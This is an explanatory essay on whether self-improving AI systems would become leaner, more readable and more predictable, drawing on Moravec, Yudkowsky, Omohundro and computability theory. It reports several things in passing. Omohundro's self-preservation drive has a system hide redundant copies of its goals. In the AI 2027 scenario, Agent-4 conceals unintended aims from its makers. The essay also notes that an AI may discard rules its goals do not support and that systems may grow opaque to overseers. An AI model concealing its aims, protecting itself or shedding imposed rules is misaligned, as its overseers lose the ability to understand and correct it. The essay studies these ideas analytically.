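# Whether self-improving AI systems would become more transparent and predictable

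## What is claimed, and the steps it depends on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to change itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed system to make more. The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky established the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards, using it for improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not only its skill at some task.

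Most of the debate about self-improving AI systems concerns how fast they would advance and whether people could stay in charge of them. Their internal structure gets less attention. Some early writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, expected that a mind able to rewrite itself would shed whatever it did not need and settle into a lean, rational design. One might draw the comforting conclusion that the workings and behavior of such a system would become easier to understand as it improved. That conclusion rests on at least four separate steps, and their plausibility depends a good deal on what it means for a system to change itself, to not need a part, and to be understood.

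### Three ways for a system to change itself

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own weights, its own program or the design of its successor, whether or not the change improves anything. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that when code modifies itself without improving, programmers typically use it for obfuscation, either to protect software from reverse engineering or to hide a virus from antivirus software. Self-modification alone therefore doesn't tend to make systems more transparent, and if anything it has been used to make them less so, so the claim has to rest on improvement. Self-improvement is self-modification that raises performance on some measure, and it is recursive when it also raises the ability to make further improvements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement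 in AI*, insist that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether that is a test suite, a proof checker or another model acting as judge.

Most current systems that improve themselves are built around a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A bare model only answers prompts. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a harness, or scaffold, which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools, stores notes and runs the model in a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as agent = model + harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent at time t as A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. A system can change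 its weights, change its scaffold, or produce a new system altogether.

By 2026, models routinely change their own weights, usually indirectly. The model writes training examples or scores its own answers, and a separate learning procedure adjusts the weights. SEAL, an example in the survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), generates its own training material, fine-tunes on it, and uses the updated model's score on a task as the reward for writing better material next time. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, call this family of methods the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard. The model in such a loop never inspects its own weights and chooses which to discard, so if useless structure disappears, the learning procedure has removed it. Some networks do alter their own weights directly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement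 in Physical AI* (2026) describes one that modifies even the part of itself that generates later modifications, though its inventors left a dedicated measurement of self-improvement to future work.

A system can also modify itself by rewriting its scaffold, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prominent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps an archive of the variants. These changes are made in text and code, which a person can read, compare with the previous version and roll back. Ren and colleagues describe such edits as "explicit and inspectable rather than absorbed into network weights". These systems also exist, and some are moving out of the laboratory, but they have limited freedom to change themselves. In the work that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the system almost always changes one sandboxed component and checks it against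 a fixed benchmark. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) notes that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss this kind of self-modification.

AI systems can so far do only part of the work of designing and training a successor. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (the stage that shapes a model after its main training) for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and Chen and colleagues know of no published system that comes closer to an AI training its successor. But people had set the objective and the range of options, and had built the model the system started from.

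The boundaries between the three are loose. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates its harness and its weights together. There is also disagreement about how much counts as self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to an AI building an entirely new system, while *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) holds that improving components under human direction is a radically different achievement from a process that sustains itself. The broader definition causes little trouble for the question of what happens to useless structure, since a part can be useless whether a human or an AI is in charge. But a result about one kind of self-modification can't simply be assumed to hold for another. Self-improvement was first pictured as a program reading and rewriting its own source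 code. Scaffold rewriting fits that picture fairly well, but most of what a present-day agent can do depends on its weights, which contain nothing like source code that people can read.

### When a part is surplus

Let J(S) be the score of a system S on some objective. A part P of the system is surplus structure, relative to that objective and a resource limit c, if removing P uses no more than c and J(S without P) ≥ J(S). Streamlining means removing such parts.

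The definition only works relative to an objective. A spare tyre is unnecessary weight if the objective is fuel economy on today's drive, but sensible to carry if the objective is ten years of driving. Agents that manage their own stored notes face the same difficulty. Ren and colleagues observe that an agent that prunes too much loses critical knowledge, while one that prunes too little accumulates outdated material and slows its retrieval. The difficulty is greater for general-purpose systems. Yampolskiy remarks that two algorithms can be compared for efficiency on a particular task, but that general-purpose software may gain in one domain while losing in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is an improvement at all. By the same reasoning, the more kinds of work a system might have to do, the fewer of its parts anyone can confidently call surplus.

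The cost matters because a part can be useless and still not worth removing. Say it costs k to carry on each run, and the system will run n more times. Finding the part, cutting it and testing the result costs r, and there is a probability q that the part was doing something after all, in which case the cut causes a loss L. Removal pays only when

nk > r + qL.

In a hypothetical example, a part that costs a thousandth of a cent per run wastes $10 over a million runs. If removing it costs $5 and carries a 1% chance of a $1,000 failure, the expected cost of removal is $15, so the part should stay. Over ten million runs, the same part wastes $100 and should be removed.

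### Transparent to whom, predictable in what

Transparency is how readily a given reader, human or machine, can work out from a system's internals what it does and why. It depends on the reader, since a processor can run compiled code that most programmers can barely read. The claim tends to shift between transparency to the system itself and transparency to outside observers. A system that understands its own parts is better placed to improve them, so self-improvement might favour transparency to the system. But the reassuring conclusion requires transparency to us, and a future system could conceivably read its own weights with ease while its engineers still could not. Today, usually neither can read them, and a model given access to its weights gets only the same mass of numbers that its engineers already have.

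Predictability can mean how well an observer can forecast a system's aims, its particular actions, or the form of its next version. Almost nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move, since anyone who reliably could would play as well as the program, but it is easy to predict that the program will play to win. For the form of the next version, Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then works on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. From then on the next version is perfectly predictable, because it will be the same as the present one, but that does not establish whether a person could understand it.

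### The four steps

With those terms in place the claim comes apart as follows.

1. The system has reason to remove surplus structure.
2. It can find that structure and remove it safely.
3. What remains is easier to read.
4. A lean or readable system is easier to predict.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The first fails when keeping useless parts has almost no downside, or when the parts serve as a safeguard. The system then has no reason to remove them, even if it could and an observer would benefit. The second fails when the system would gain from being leaner but cannot tell a useless part from one that matters once in a million runs. Some understanding of the parts helps but is not strictly necessary, because the system can also delete parts at random and keep the deletions that do no damage on a test. This method misses any damage the test cannot detect, and it allows a system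 to streamline itself without being transparent even to itself.

The third step fails when the cutting succeeds but what remains is denser than what it replaced. Web developers do this deliberately when they "minify" code by removing spacing and shortening names to a letter or two. The smaller file does the same job, but hardly anyone can follow it.

Step 4 combines two different arguments with an "or". The first is that a lean system, with no leftover habits or conflicting subsystems, will pursue a consistent set of aims, so an observer who knows those aims knows roughly what to expect, even if its workings are unreadable. The second is that an observer who can follow the system's workings can trace what it will do. The chess program is a problem for both arguments, at least for predicting particular moves, because an observer who knows its aim still can't tell which move it will make, and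 following its code by hand would take longer than the game. It is much less of a problem for someone who only wants to know what the program is trying to do.

### A sorting program

A program that sorts lists of whole numbers might have a core routine of about ten lines, which goes through the list and moves each number left until it meets one that is no bigger. The program might also have a branch for lists with fewer than zero items, which never runs because no such list exists. It might store a table of sorted results for all 1,000 lists of three single-digit numbers and check that table before sorting. It might also include a dozen comments in English explaining why the routine works.

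Deleting the branch saves the machine a few bytes and one quick check per run. It helps anyone auditing the program more, because they no longer have to work out when the branch would run, and proving that it never runs can take longer than reading the rest of the program. The proof is trivial in this case, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether a given branch will ever run, which is one reason to worry about step 2. A cautious engineer may also have added the branch on purpose, in case a fault elsewhere gave the program a corrupted length.

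Deleting the table frees the memory that held 1,000 answers but makes the program a little slower on short lists, where it now needs up to three comparisons instead of a single look-up. Whether the table was surplus depends on how much memory is worth relative to time. If nearly every request is for three digits and speed is the objective, a self-improving program that started without the table would add it. Someone reading the program is better off without the table, because one rule now covers every list, whereas before, a single wrong entry could have made the program fail only on 4, 1, 7. So this deletion also makes the program's particular actions easier to predict.

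The comments are a difficult case for the claim. Deleting them shortens the source file but doesn't improve how the program runs, because the compiler discards them before the program starts. A system that measured its leanness by the length of its source would cut the comments early, removing the lines that help a human reader most. But if the program's next editor is a language model working on its own scaffold, comments take up room in the model's prompt and may also prevent a bad edit. They could therefore be unnecessary for sorting but useful for further self-improvement. This gives a recursive system some reason to keep notes, though the notes might not be useful to a human.

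If the table was correct, the program returns the same lists after all three deletions as it did before. Someone who knew it was a sorting program could already have predicted every output without opening the file.

### Where the evidence bears

Step 1 can be assessed using arguments about what a rational agent would do with limited resources, and using evolution experiments in which selection either penalizes useless parts or fails to. Experiments that remove parts of trained networks bear mainly on step 2, since they show how much can be removed and whether anyone can find it. They also bear on step 3 when researchers examine what is left, as do mathematical results about short programs. The theory of rational choice and measurements of how consistently more capable models behave are relevant to step 4.

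In much of this evidence, a training procedure, natural selection, or a researcher with a pruning algorithm does the cutting, rather than the system itself. Agents that rewrite their own code come closest to a direct test of steps 1 and 2 together, though so far only in the scaffold. Software and frontier models in use test all the steps at once, but when the result is neither lean nor readable, it can be hard to tell which step failed.

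## Early arguments that improving minds shed surplus structure

Moravec's version of the argument is about minds that started out as human. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Human minds uploaded from brains into software live there beside programs that never had a body. They all trade for the memory space and computing time they need to survive. An entity that produces too little to pay for what it uses shrinks and eventually disappears, or merges with another.

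### The cost of carrying a body

Uploads are at a disadvantage in this market because they need simulated bodies and surroundings. Moravec points out that people floating in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and he concludes that a human mind can't do entirely without a body. He estimates that the mind itself would fit into 10^15 bits and supposes that the body and surroundings would take a thousand times more, or about 99.9% of the upload's storage. The upload also needs extra computing time, both for software to present each piece of data as a physical object, such as an accounting entry as a gold coin, and for the mind to work back from the coin to the number.

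Moravec expects most uploads to economise. They would first replace the body simulation, and the parts of the mind that interpret sense data, with simpler programs that had about the same effect on their experience. An upload would still see colours and faces, but the system would represent only the details the upload noticed. Next, the upload might buy programs from the AIs to replace some of its innermost mental processes. It would gradually come to resemble the AIs, until its thinking kept no trace of a body.

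This is a good argument for step 1, the claim that a system has reason to remove surplus structure. Memory has a price, the simulation uses a great deal of it, and competitors without one can undercut those who keep it. But the argument depends on the mind's history: it has an expensive body simulation because it grew up in a body and then moved somewhere bodies are useless. The AIs in the story are streamlined from the start. Moravec's model for them is the chess program, which works with a compact mathematical description of the position and doesn't represent the wooden pieces or a staring opponent. He doesn't discuss whether a mind like that would accumulate surplus structure of its own as it grew, or whether it would remove it.

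The upload in the story deletes very little outright. It can't switch off its senses, because the rest of the mind depends on them, so it needs a substitute for each thing it removes. Moravec also allows that a few uploads might never streamline at all, and might instead find a niche selling human-flavoured art, for which their convoluted design would be an asset.

Moravec credits the final, bodiless mind with "clarity of thought", but he means clarity for the mind itself and doesn't say whether anyone else could read it. The buyer of a replacement module doesn't need to know how it works, and Moravec calls the resulting minds "very unhuman", with affairs as remote from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria. If anything, a human observer would have understood the cluttered upload better, since its clutter consisted of faces, coins and books.

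### Features that need a reason to exist

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) involves neither a market nor minds that start out human. It is about what Yudkowsky calls a seed AI, which its programmers design for self-understanding and recursive self-improvement and which has full access to its own source code. He argues that a feature of such an AI can survive repeated self-modification only if the AI's picture of itself includes the feature and its goals justify keeping it. Otherwise the AI may discard the feature "as dead code".

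His example is a sorting algorithm. If somebody swaps the AI's fast algorithm for a slow one, the AI will swap it back when it notices. If they also delete its memory of the fast one, the AI will eventually reinvent it or find something better. The process that removes unjustified parts also restores justified ones, so the design settles on whatever serves the AI's goals.

On Yudkowsky's account, a harmless leftover that uses almost no memory or time is still vulnerable to removal because no goal supports it, though it can survive indefinitely in a system that only economizes on memory and time. Even a feature that uses a lot of both is safe as long as some goal supports it. His argument is stronger than one based on resource use in one respect, since it also covers leftovers that use very little, but it requires much more of the AI, which has to know what each of its features is for. Yudkowsky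 says that this applies to mature AIs, and that a young one would be unable to spot most of its own inconsistencies.

The structure he most expects an AI to shed is also structure a worried observer would not choose to remove. He was arguing against people who hoped to control AIs by adding prohibitions to the code, and he claimed that an AI would discard a prohibition its own goals didn't support, as it would any other unjustified patch. Yet an explicit rule against some action might be one of the easiest parts of the system for a programmer to find and understand. Removing it would make the design more consistent but the AI's conduct harder to forecast, at least for anyone who had been relying on the rule.

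Yudkowsky proposes a separate rule that the AI should never try to conceal its actions or its state of mind from the programmers. He does not treat this transparency as a result of shedding surplus structure. To follow the rule, the AI would need a model of what the programmers believe about it, and it would have to see that programmers with an accurate picture can find and correct its faults. Concealment would then look like a mistake by the AI's own standards. The argument covers only an AI that wants its faults corrected, which is a much narrower category than AIs that can rewrite themselves.

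### What evolution could not tidy

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that an AI with access to its code could escape problems that evolved minds can't. Programmers "refactor" a program when they reorganise its code without changing what it does. Evolution never does this, he says, because it can't make several changes at once that are harmful separately and useful only together. The genetic code has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning one of the redundant words to a new amino acid might be useful, but it would wreck almost everything built on the old meaning unless millions of other changes happened throughout the genome at the same time. A programmer can plan such a coordinated change, and in principle an AI working on itself could too.

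Evolved minds also carry what he calls misoptimizations, traits that helped our ancestors reproduce but now conflict with what we want. He suggests that if people could edit their own source code, they would enjoy lettuce as much as chocolate. Readers could take this as a prediction that self-improving minds will be simpler than ours.

But in the same paper, Yudkowsky opposes simplicity as a goal in AI and blames much of the field's past failure on the search for a single simple principle of intelligence. He expects a successful AI to start out primitive and become complex, mostly through elaboration, with "occasional refactoring". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, also expects growth. For Hall, the most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities is to write more code, and he compares a software mind to a young animal growing into a large one. A mind can shed some structure and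 still grow larger overall.

Yudkowsky also worries about simplifying a design that one doesn't fully understand. His concern is with human programmers who borrow from the human mind and leave out whatever looks unnecessary. For example, he cites evidence from patients with brain damage that the brain's machinery for recognising faces also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds. A designer who left it out because an early AI would have little need to recognise faces might lose something general. An AI editing itself would face the same problem at step 2. Access to its source code would let it remove a part, but it would still have to know what the part was doing.

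He also distinguishes between making software faster and organising it better, which the later debate often conflates. An optimizing compiler, which turns source code into fast machine instructions, speeds software up but puts no pressure on it to be better organised. A system could therefore spend years making itself faster and still be as badly organised as when it started.

### Equal returns from every part

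Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) gives the most general account of why a self-improving system would reorganise itself, and the one closest to mathematics. Omohundro notes that any computation or physical task uses space, time, matter and energy, and that having more of these makes almost any goal easier to reach. A rational system therefore has reason to use its resources more efficiently, whatever its goal. He calls this the efficiency drive, where a drive is a tendency that holds unless the system's goals explicitly reward doing otherwise.

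The efficiency drive leads to what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. For example, a designer of the human body would have to divide limited space between the heart and the lungs. If a little more heart would do more good than a little more lung, the designer should give some of the lungs' space to the heart. The division is best when a little more of either would do the same amount of good. He thinks one of the first things a self-improving system will do is rebalance itself this way, until all its parts make equal marginal contributions.

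Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derives the same result for two programs that share a fixed amount of space. Some hypothetical numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that module A takes 900/a milliseconds to do its job when it has a megabytes of memory, that module B takes 100/b milliseconds when it has b megabytes, and that they have 40 megabytes between them. The system wants to minimise

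900/a + 100/b, subject to a + b = 40.

With 20 megabytes each, the total is 45 + 5 = 50 milliseconds. Moving one megabyte from B to A speeds A up by about 2.1 milliseconds and slows B down by about 0.3, so the total falls. Further moves reduce the total until A has 30 megabytes and B has 10, when it is 30 + 10 = 40 milliseconds. At that point the marginal savings, 900/a² and 100/b², are both 1 millisecond per megabyte, and a shift in either direction increases the total.

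So far the principle has not removed any part, but it can. Suppose there is an optional third module, a store of past answers, that saves half a millisecond for every megabyte it receives. Although the store is useful, it should get no memory, because each megabyte it took would slow A or B by a full millisecond. If the budget doubles to 80 megabytes, A and B on their own would take 60 and 20, and the last megabyte given to either would save only a quarter of a millisecond, so the store should now get some memory.

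Under this principle, a system with scarce resources may therefore cut even useful parts, while one with plentiful resources keeps parts that help only a little. Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to have a drive to acquire more resources, and a system that succeeded would have less and less reason to be lean. The efficiency argument implies that memory should go to the parts where it does the most good, but it doesn't imply that the system will be small.

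Omohundro applies the same reasoning to memories, whose only purpose, he says, is to help the system make better decisions later. If the system meets a tiger and learns something that could save its life, it should give that memory full space. The system might compress a less important memory, merge a still less important one with others into a general model, and forget the least useful, such as a memory of an experience that will never recur.

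This is a sensible way to manage memory, but it could make the system's behavior harder to explain later. The general model keeps what was learned from past incidents but not the record of the incidents themselves. An auditor might find that the system avoids a certain supplier but be unable to discover which incident was responsible, because the system discarded the details of an event that would not recur. Compression removes structure that the system doesn't need for its decisions, even if an auditor would need it, unless somebody has made answering the auditor's questions part of the goal.

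### Complicated, duplicated and hidden

Omohundro himself did not infer that efficient systems would be readable. In the Summit talk, he gives an example of the optimisation he expects. Most computers have a large main memory and a small, fast cache, and moving data between them takes time. He says a self-improving system would readily keep its data compressed in main memory and unpack it in the cache, which might improve overall performance but would probably be so complicated that "no human programmer would do it".

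The Stanford talk gives a more general reason to expect this. For any task, Omohundro draws a curve of the possible trade-offs between program size and average running time. The most straightforward program lies somewhere in the middle. An optimiser can make it smaller, for instance by compressing it, but it then runs more slowly because it has to unpack as it goes. The optimiser can also make it larger and faster, for instance by writing out a loop's steps one after another to avoid the overhead of looping, or by making a specialised version of the code for each common situation. At the extreme, the program becomes a table of every answer. Omohundro considers the larger and faster direction more interesting in practice, because space is fairly easy to come by.

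A person would probably find the straightforward version easiest to follow in most cases. If so, optimisation tends to lead away from readability in both directions. The exceptions are programs that start out needlessly convoluted, because the first few improvements might bring them closer to the straightforward version before later ones move them past it.

Short programs can also be hard to check. Omohundro recalls a piece of code of about 30 lines, written in a parallel programming language, that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined for about six months before one of them noticed that an obscure sequence of events could make it fail. He concluded that people shouldn't be the ones to decide whether code is correct, and he wanted systems that generate code together with a proof that it meets a specification. A person could then rely on a program without being able to read it,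 but only as far as the specification covered what the person cared about.

Efficiency is only one of four drives in the Summit talk, and another, self-preservation, favors keeping some surplus structure. Omohundro expects a system to protect its utility function, which encodes its preferences, by making copies and locking them away in safe places. "Redundancy will be very important to them", he says. A second copy adds nothing to current performance, so it could look like an obvious thing to cut, but the system would need it if the first were damaged. He also imagines a weak system scrambling its energy supply in a way that only it can unscramble, so that a stronger rival would gain nothing by seizing it. His example is about energy rather than thought, but the same reasoning would apply to any internal structure that a rival could exploit by reading it.

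In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that the behaviour of self-improving systems would be predictable in an important sense, because self-improvement makes them converge on the rational decision-maker of economic theory. This claim is about how the systems choose, so a person could accept it and still expect their code to be unreadable.

### Whether a self-improver has to understand itself

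Later versions of the argument rest mainly on a different premise, that a system can't improve what it doesn't understand. If so, a self-improving system must at least be legible to itself. It is easy to read this argument into the early texts because their definitions include self-understanding. Omohundro defines a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself, and in the Stanford talk he adds that it has formal models of its program, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. Yudkowsky's seed AI is designed for self-understanding from the outset.

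Many systems improve without meeting the definition, so it can't settle what happens to them. Yudkowsky himself describes evolution as design and testing with zero intelligence, and it produced the human brain. In his 2002 paper, even a seed AI understands itself only by degrees. At first it can rewrite code without grasping what the code is for, like a compiler. Later it might see that two quite different pieces of code serve the same purpose, and later still connect a measure of its own usefulness to a particular algorithm. It can make improvements at every stage, but the weaker it is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. Small changes need only a test of whether they improve the system, so the defensible version of the claim is that self-understanding helps with large, deliberate redesigns.

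The difficulty is much greater for neural networks, because their weights are not source code in any useful sense. LessWrong's wiki article *Seed AI* says that some architectures, including neural networks, may make self-improvement much harder than it would be for an AI built for self-modification. The AI could try to get around this by converting its network into ordinary code and then proceeding as Yudkowsky and Omohundro imagined. A short script could print the network's multiplications and additions as a program, but the program would contain billions of unexplained numbers and be no easier to understand than the network. A useful conversion would have to find the concepts and procedures behind the numbers and give the same results without the numbers. Whether that is possible for a large network is an experimental question.

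Another view is that no conversion is necessary, because networks already improve by training. Current methods give this view some support, since the model in the usual training loop never inspects its own weights. If training continues to work, a system could improve for a long time without becoming legible even to itself. Training might eventually stop producing improvements, which would give the system a stronger reason to study its own circuitry, but that need would arise late, if at all.

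*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows something like this path. Its AIs are neural networks that improve through training for most of the story. In one of the two endings, a model called Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and uses that knowledge to turn a tangle of circuits into a faster, more orderly mind. This closely resembles the old streamlining argument, with circuits in place of source code. However, the people who built Agent-4 don't gain the same understanding of it, and it hides from them aims that they did not intend. The scenario is a coherent account of how a system could come to understand itself while remaining opaque and dangerous to its makers, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

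The two kinds of legibility might diverge for ordinary reasons, even without deceit. Yudkowsky suggests that a seed AI could have a sense for code comparable to human sight, whereas a human programmer is like a blind painter who has to place each dot by reasoning. An AI with such a sense could immediately understand a design that a person would need years to trace. Its internal vocabulary might also drift away from ours. Omohundro applies the resource balance principle to language as well as memory, so the concepts a system uses most get the shortest words, and people may have no words for those concepts. The AI might be the only one able to translate them, and an efficient AI would have no reason to do so unless its goals, or the people who could still change those goals, gave it one.

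## What theory says about whether smaller programs are easier to read

Streamlining a program safely requires knowing what each part does on untested inputs. Computer scientists have known since the mid-twentieth century that no general method can determine this. Later work on very short programs gives some reason to think that a thoroughly streamlined program would also be hard to read. These results bear on step 2 (safe removal) and step 3 (readability) of the claim. They are exact, but several apply more narrowly than they seem to.

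### No general test for useless code

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, is about properties of what a program computes, such as returning the square of its input, rather than properties of its code, such as containing a loop. If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

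No procedure can always tell whether part of a program is surplus, meaning that the program would compute the same thing without it. To see why, take any program A that needs no input, and write a program T that receives a whole number n, runs A for n steps, and returns 1 if A has finished by then and 0 otherwise. If A never finishes, T always returns 0, so the code that runs A is surplus. If A finishes after a trillion steps, T returns 1 whenever n is at least a trillion, so that code is needed. A procedure that always recognised surplus code could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

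The theorem rules out a procedure that always answers correctly, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a definite answer. It also doesn't rule out deleting parts of a program and checking what remains against a fixed set of tests, though this method misses any damage the tests don't cover.

The theorem also does not apply to a program that accepts only finitely many inputs, such as a circuit of fixed size or a single pass through a neural network, because every input could in principle be tried. Finding all the surplus in such a program is therefore logically possible, but it can take too much computation. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Shortcuts exist for many circuits, though probably not for all. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) point out in *On Best-Possible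 Obfuscation* that even for a simple kind of logical formula, checking whether two formulas always agree is "co-NP-complete", which means that nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

### What compilers remove anyway

Compilers routinely remove useless code. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) gives a three-step example: set x to 1, add 1 to y, set x to 2. The first step is useless because nothing reads x before the third step overwrites it. A compiler can discover this by liveness analysis, which works backwards through the program, tracking which variables a later step might still read. The compiler can then replace the first step with an instruction that does nothing.

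Where the program might take either of two branches, the analysis assumes that both are possible and keeps whatever either branch would need. It gets around Rice's theorem by keeping some steps that don't matter so that it never deletes one that does.

Compilers also miss surplus code that they could have found. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) reports five bugs in which compilers failed to identify and remove dead code. In one case, GCC, a widely used compiler, replaced a loop with the constant it always produced, but no longer did so when the researchers added two conditions that could never hold. An older version of GCC had handled the same code, but its developers had since reworked the part that tracks which values a variable can take. The researchers also found loops that GCC and another compiler, LLVM, reduced to a constant when set to produce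 fast code, but left in place when set to produce small code.

These failures are ordinary engineering faults rather than consequences of Rice's theorem, since another version or setting of the same compiler did find the useless code. A more capable system would presumably make fewer of them. The GCC case is still a warning for a system that edits its own tools, because a change to the optimiser made it worse at finding useless code.

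### Never knowing that the job is done

A self-improving system that has removed all the excess code it can find may be unable to prove that none is left. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces exactly the same output. Every output that a program can produce has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many of them. Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, shows that hardly any of them can be proved elegant. If a mathematical theory proves only true statements, and a program of N bits can generate all its theorems, then the theory can't prove that any program larger than N + c bits is elegant, where c is a fixed number.

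The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theory proved that some program larger than N + c bits was elegant. Then one could write a program B that searches the theory's proofs for the first such result, runs the program Q that it identifies, and returns Q's output. B needs N bits for the theory and c bits for the routine that does the searching and running. B is therefore smaller than Q but has the same output, so Q is not elegant, which contradicts the theory's result. Since only finitely many programs have N + c bits or fewer, Chaitin concludes in *Algorithmic information theory* that a given set of axioms can establish the elegance of only finitely many programs.

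If, hypothetically, the theory took 100,000 bits and the routine 10,000, the limit would be 110,000 bits, or just under 14 kilobytes. Most useful software is far larger. A system could still prove in many cases that its new version is smaller than the old one and does the same thing, and it could raise the limit by adopting new axioms. It might even reach the smallest possible version of itself, but it would have no proof that it had. Anyone reading the code would have no proof either, so they couldn't infer that an odd passage must be there for a reason, however long the system had spent shrinking its code.

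Chaitin believes his theory has no practical applications. One reason to agree with him here is that it measures only size, and a program of minimum size may take an extremely long time to run.

If speed matters more than size, there may be no best version. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 applies to any computable amount of speed-up, such as from 2^t steps to t steps. For each amount, there is a computable function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. These replacements can continue forever. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program, which ran out of improvements after a few passes, would never run out on such a function if it could find the faster programs, but the theorem gives no method for finding them.

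The functions in Blum's proof are contrived, and many ordinary tasks have methods that are close to the best possible. But the proof gives a hint of what extreme optimisation might look like to a reader. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an online essay about whether intelligent programs can stay readable, sketches the proof informally. In the sketch, the faster programs replace long calculations with a table of answers. One entry might record that a certain program never finishes, which could be true without being provable from the usual axioms of mathematics. Someone reading the faster program would see the entry but no explanation of it.

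### What the machine can do without

Ordinary optimisation also makes programs harder to read, even when it introduces no errors. Suppose a program converts weeks to days by calculating 7 × weeks. Shifting a binary number three places to the left multiplies it by 8, much as adding three zeros to a whole decimal number multiplies it by 1,000. On many processors, a shift and a subtraction together are faster than a multiplication, so the compiler may calculate 8 × weeks − weeks instead. For 5 weeks, the shift turns 101 (5 in binary) into 101000 (40), and subtracting 5 gives 35 days.

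The result is right for every x, but the number 7 no longer appears. A reader who saw a 7 next to the word "weeks" would have guessed the purpose immediately. Now they have to do some algebra and then work out why the program multiplies by 7. This takes a few seconds for one line, but a large program may contain many thousands of such changes, with the steps of one calculation mixed with the steps of others.

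Minification removes more. Here is a short function that a shop's website might use:

```
// Members pay no delivery charge on orders of £50 or more.
function deliveryCharge(orderTotal, isMember) {
  const freeDeliveryThreshold = 50;
  const standardCharge = 4;
  if (isMember && orderTotal >= freeDeliveryThreshold) {
    return 0;
  }
  return standardCharge;
}
```

And here is the same function after minification:

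```
function d(t,m){return m&&t>=50?0:4}
```

The first version has about 270 characters and the second has 36, but they return the same answer for every order. A programmer can work out that the second returns 0 when m is true and t is at least 50, and 4 otherwise. They can't tell that it has anything to do with delivery or pounds, because that information was only in the names and the comment, which the machine never used.

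The comment also let a reader catch mistakes. If the shop's rule is £50 and somebody accidentally types 500 into the code, the code in the first version won't match the comment, and a careful reader will notice. The second version states the rule only once, so the reader has nothing to compare it with.

Boundaries between modules can disappear in the same way. Suppose another function adds £3 for gift wrapping, and the checkout page calls both. For a non-member who wants wrapping, an optimiser can merge the two functions into the page's own code and add 7 to the total. This runs faster, but neither charge appears separately in the merged code. If delivery goes up to £5, someone with only the merged version has to work out that the 7 was 4 + 3, whereas someone with the original program changes one number. The division into functions doesn't help the processor, but an AI editing its own code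 might keep it for the same reason it might keep comments. It could then keep a well-organised source and run a separate optimised copy, as human programmers do.

Cryptographers noticed long ago that translating a program for a machine can make it harder to read. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) quotes a suggestion by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, for a "one-way compiler" that would turn an easily understood program into machine language that nobody could translate back. Diffie and Hellman also proposed adding unneeded variables and statements to confuse readers, and removing these would make a program easier to read. So the effect of streamlining depends on what is removed. The machine needs neither junk statements nor useful comments, so a system that removes surplus only for efficiency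 has no reason to treat them differently.

### Why a shortest program looks random

At the extreme, a program with no surplus of any kind has no visible patterns either. Write H(p) for the size of the smallest program that prints the text p, and |p| for the length of p itself. Chaitin's lectures include the result that if p is an elegant program, then

H(p) = |p| + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that stays below a fixed limit however long p is. In other words, nobody can compress the text of an elegant program by more than a fixed amount.

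To see why, suppose a much shorter program q printed the text of p. Then a program that runs q, and then runs whatever q prints, would produce the same output as p. This program would be only a few bits longer than q, so it would be shorter than p, and p would not be elegant.

*New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* describes incompressible strings as patternless, because any pattern in them could be used to shorten the description. People rely on such patterns when they read code. They recognise a loop because it resembles other loops, or see that two modules have the same layout and study only one of them. In a shortest program, any similarity between modules has already been used to shorten the text, so reading one bit helps very little in predicting the next.

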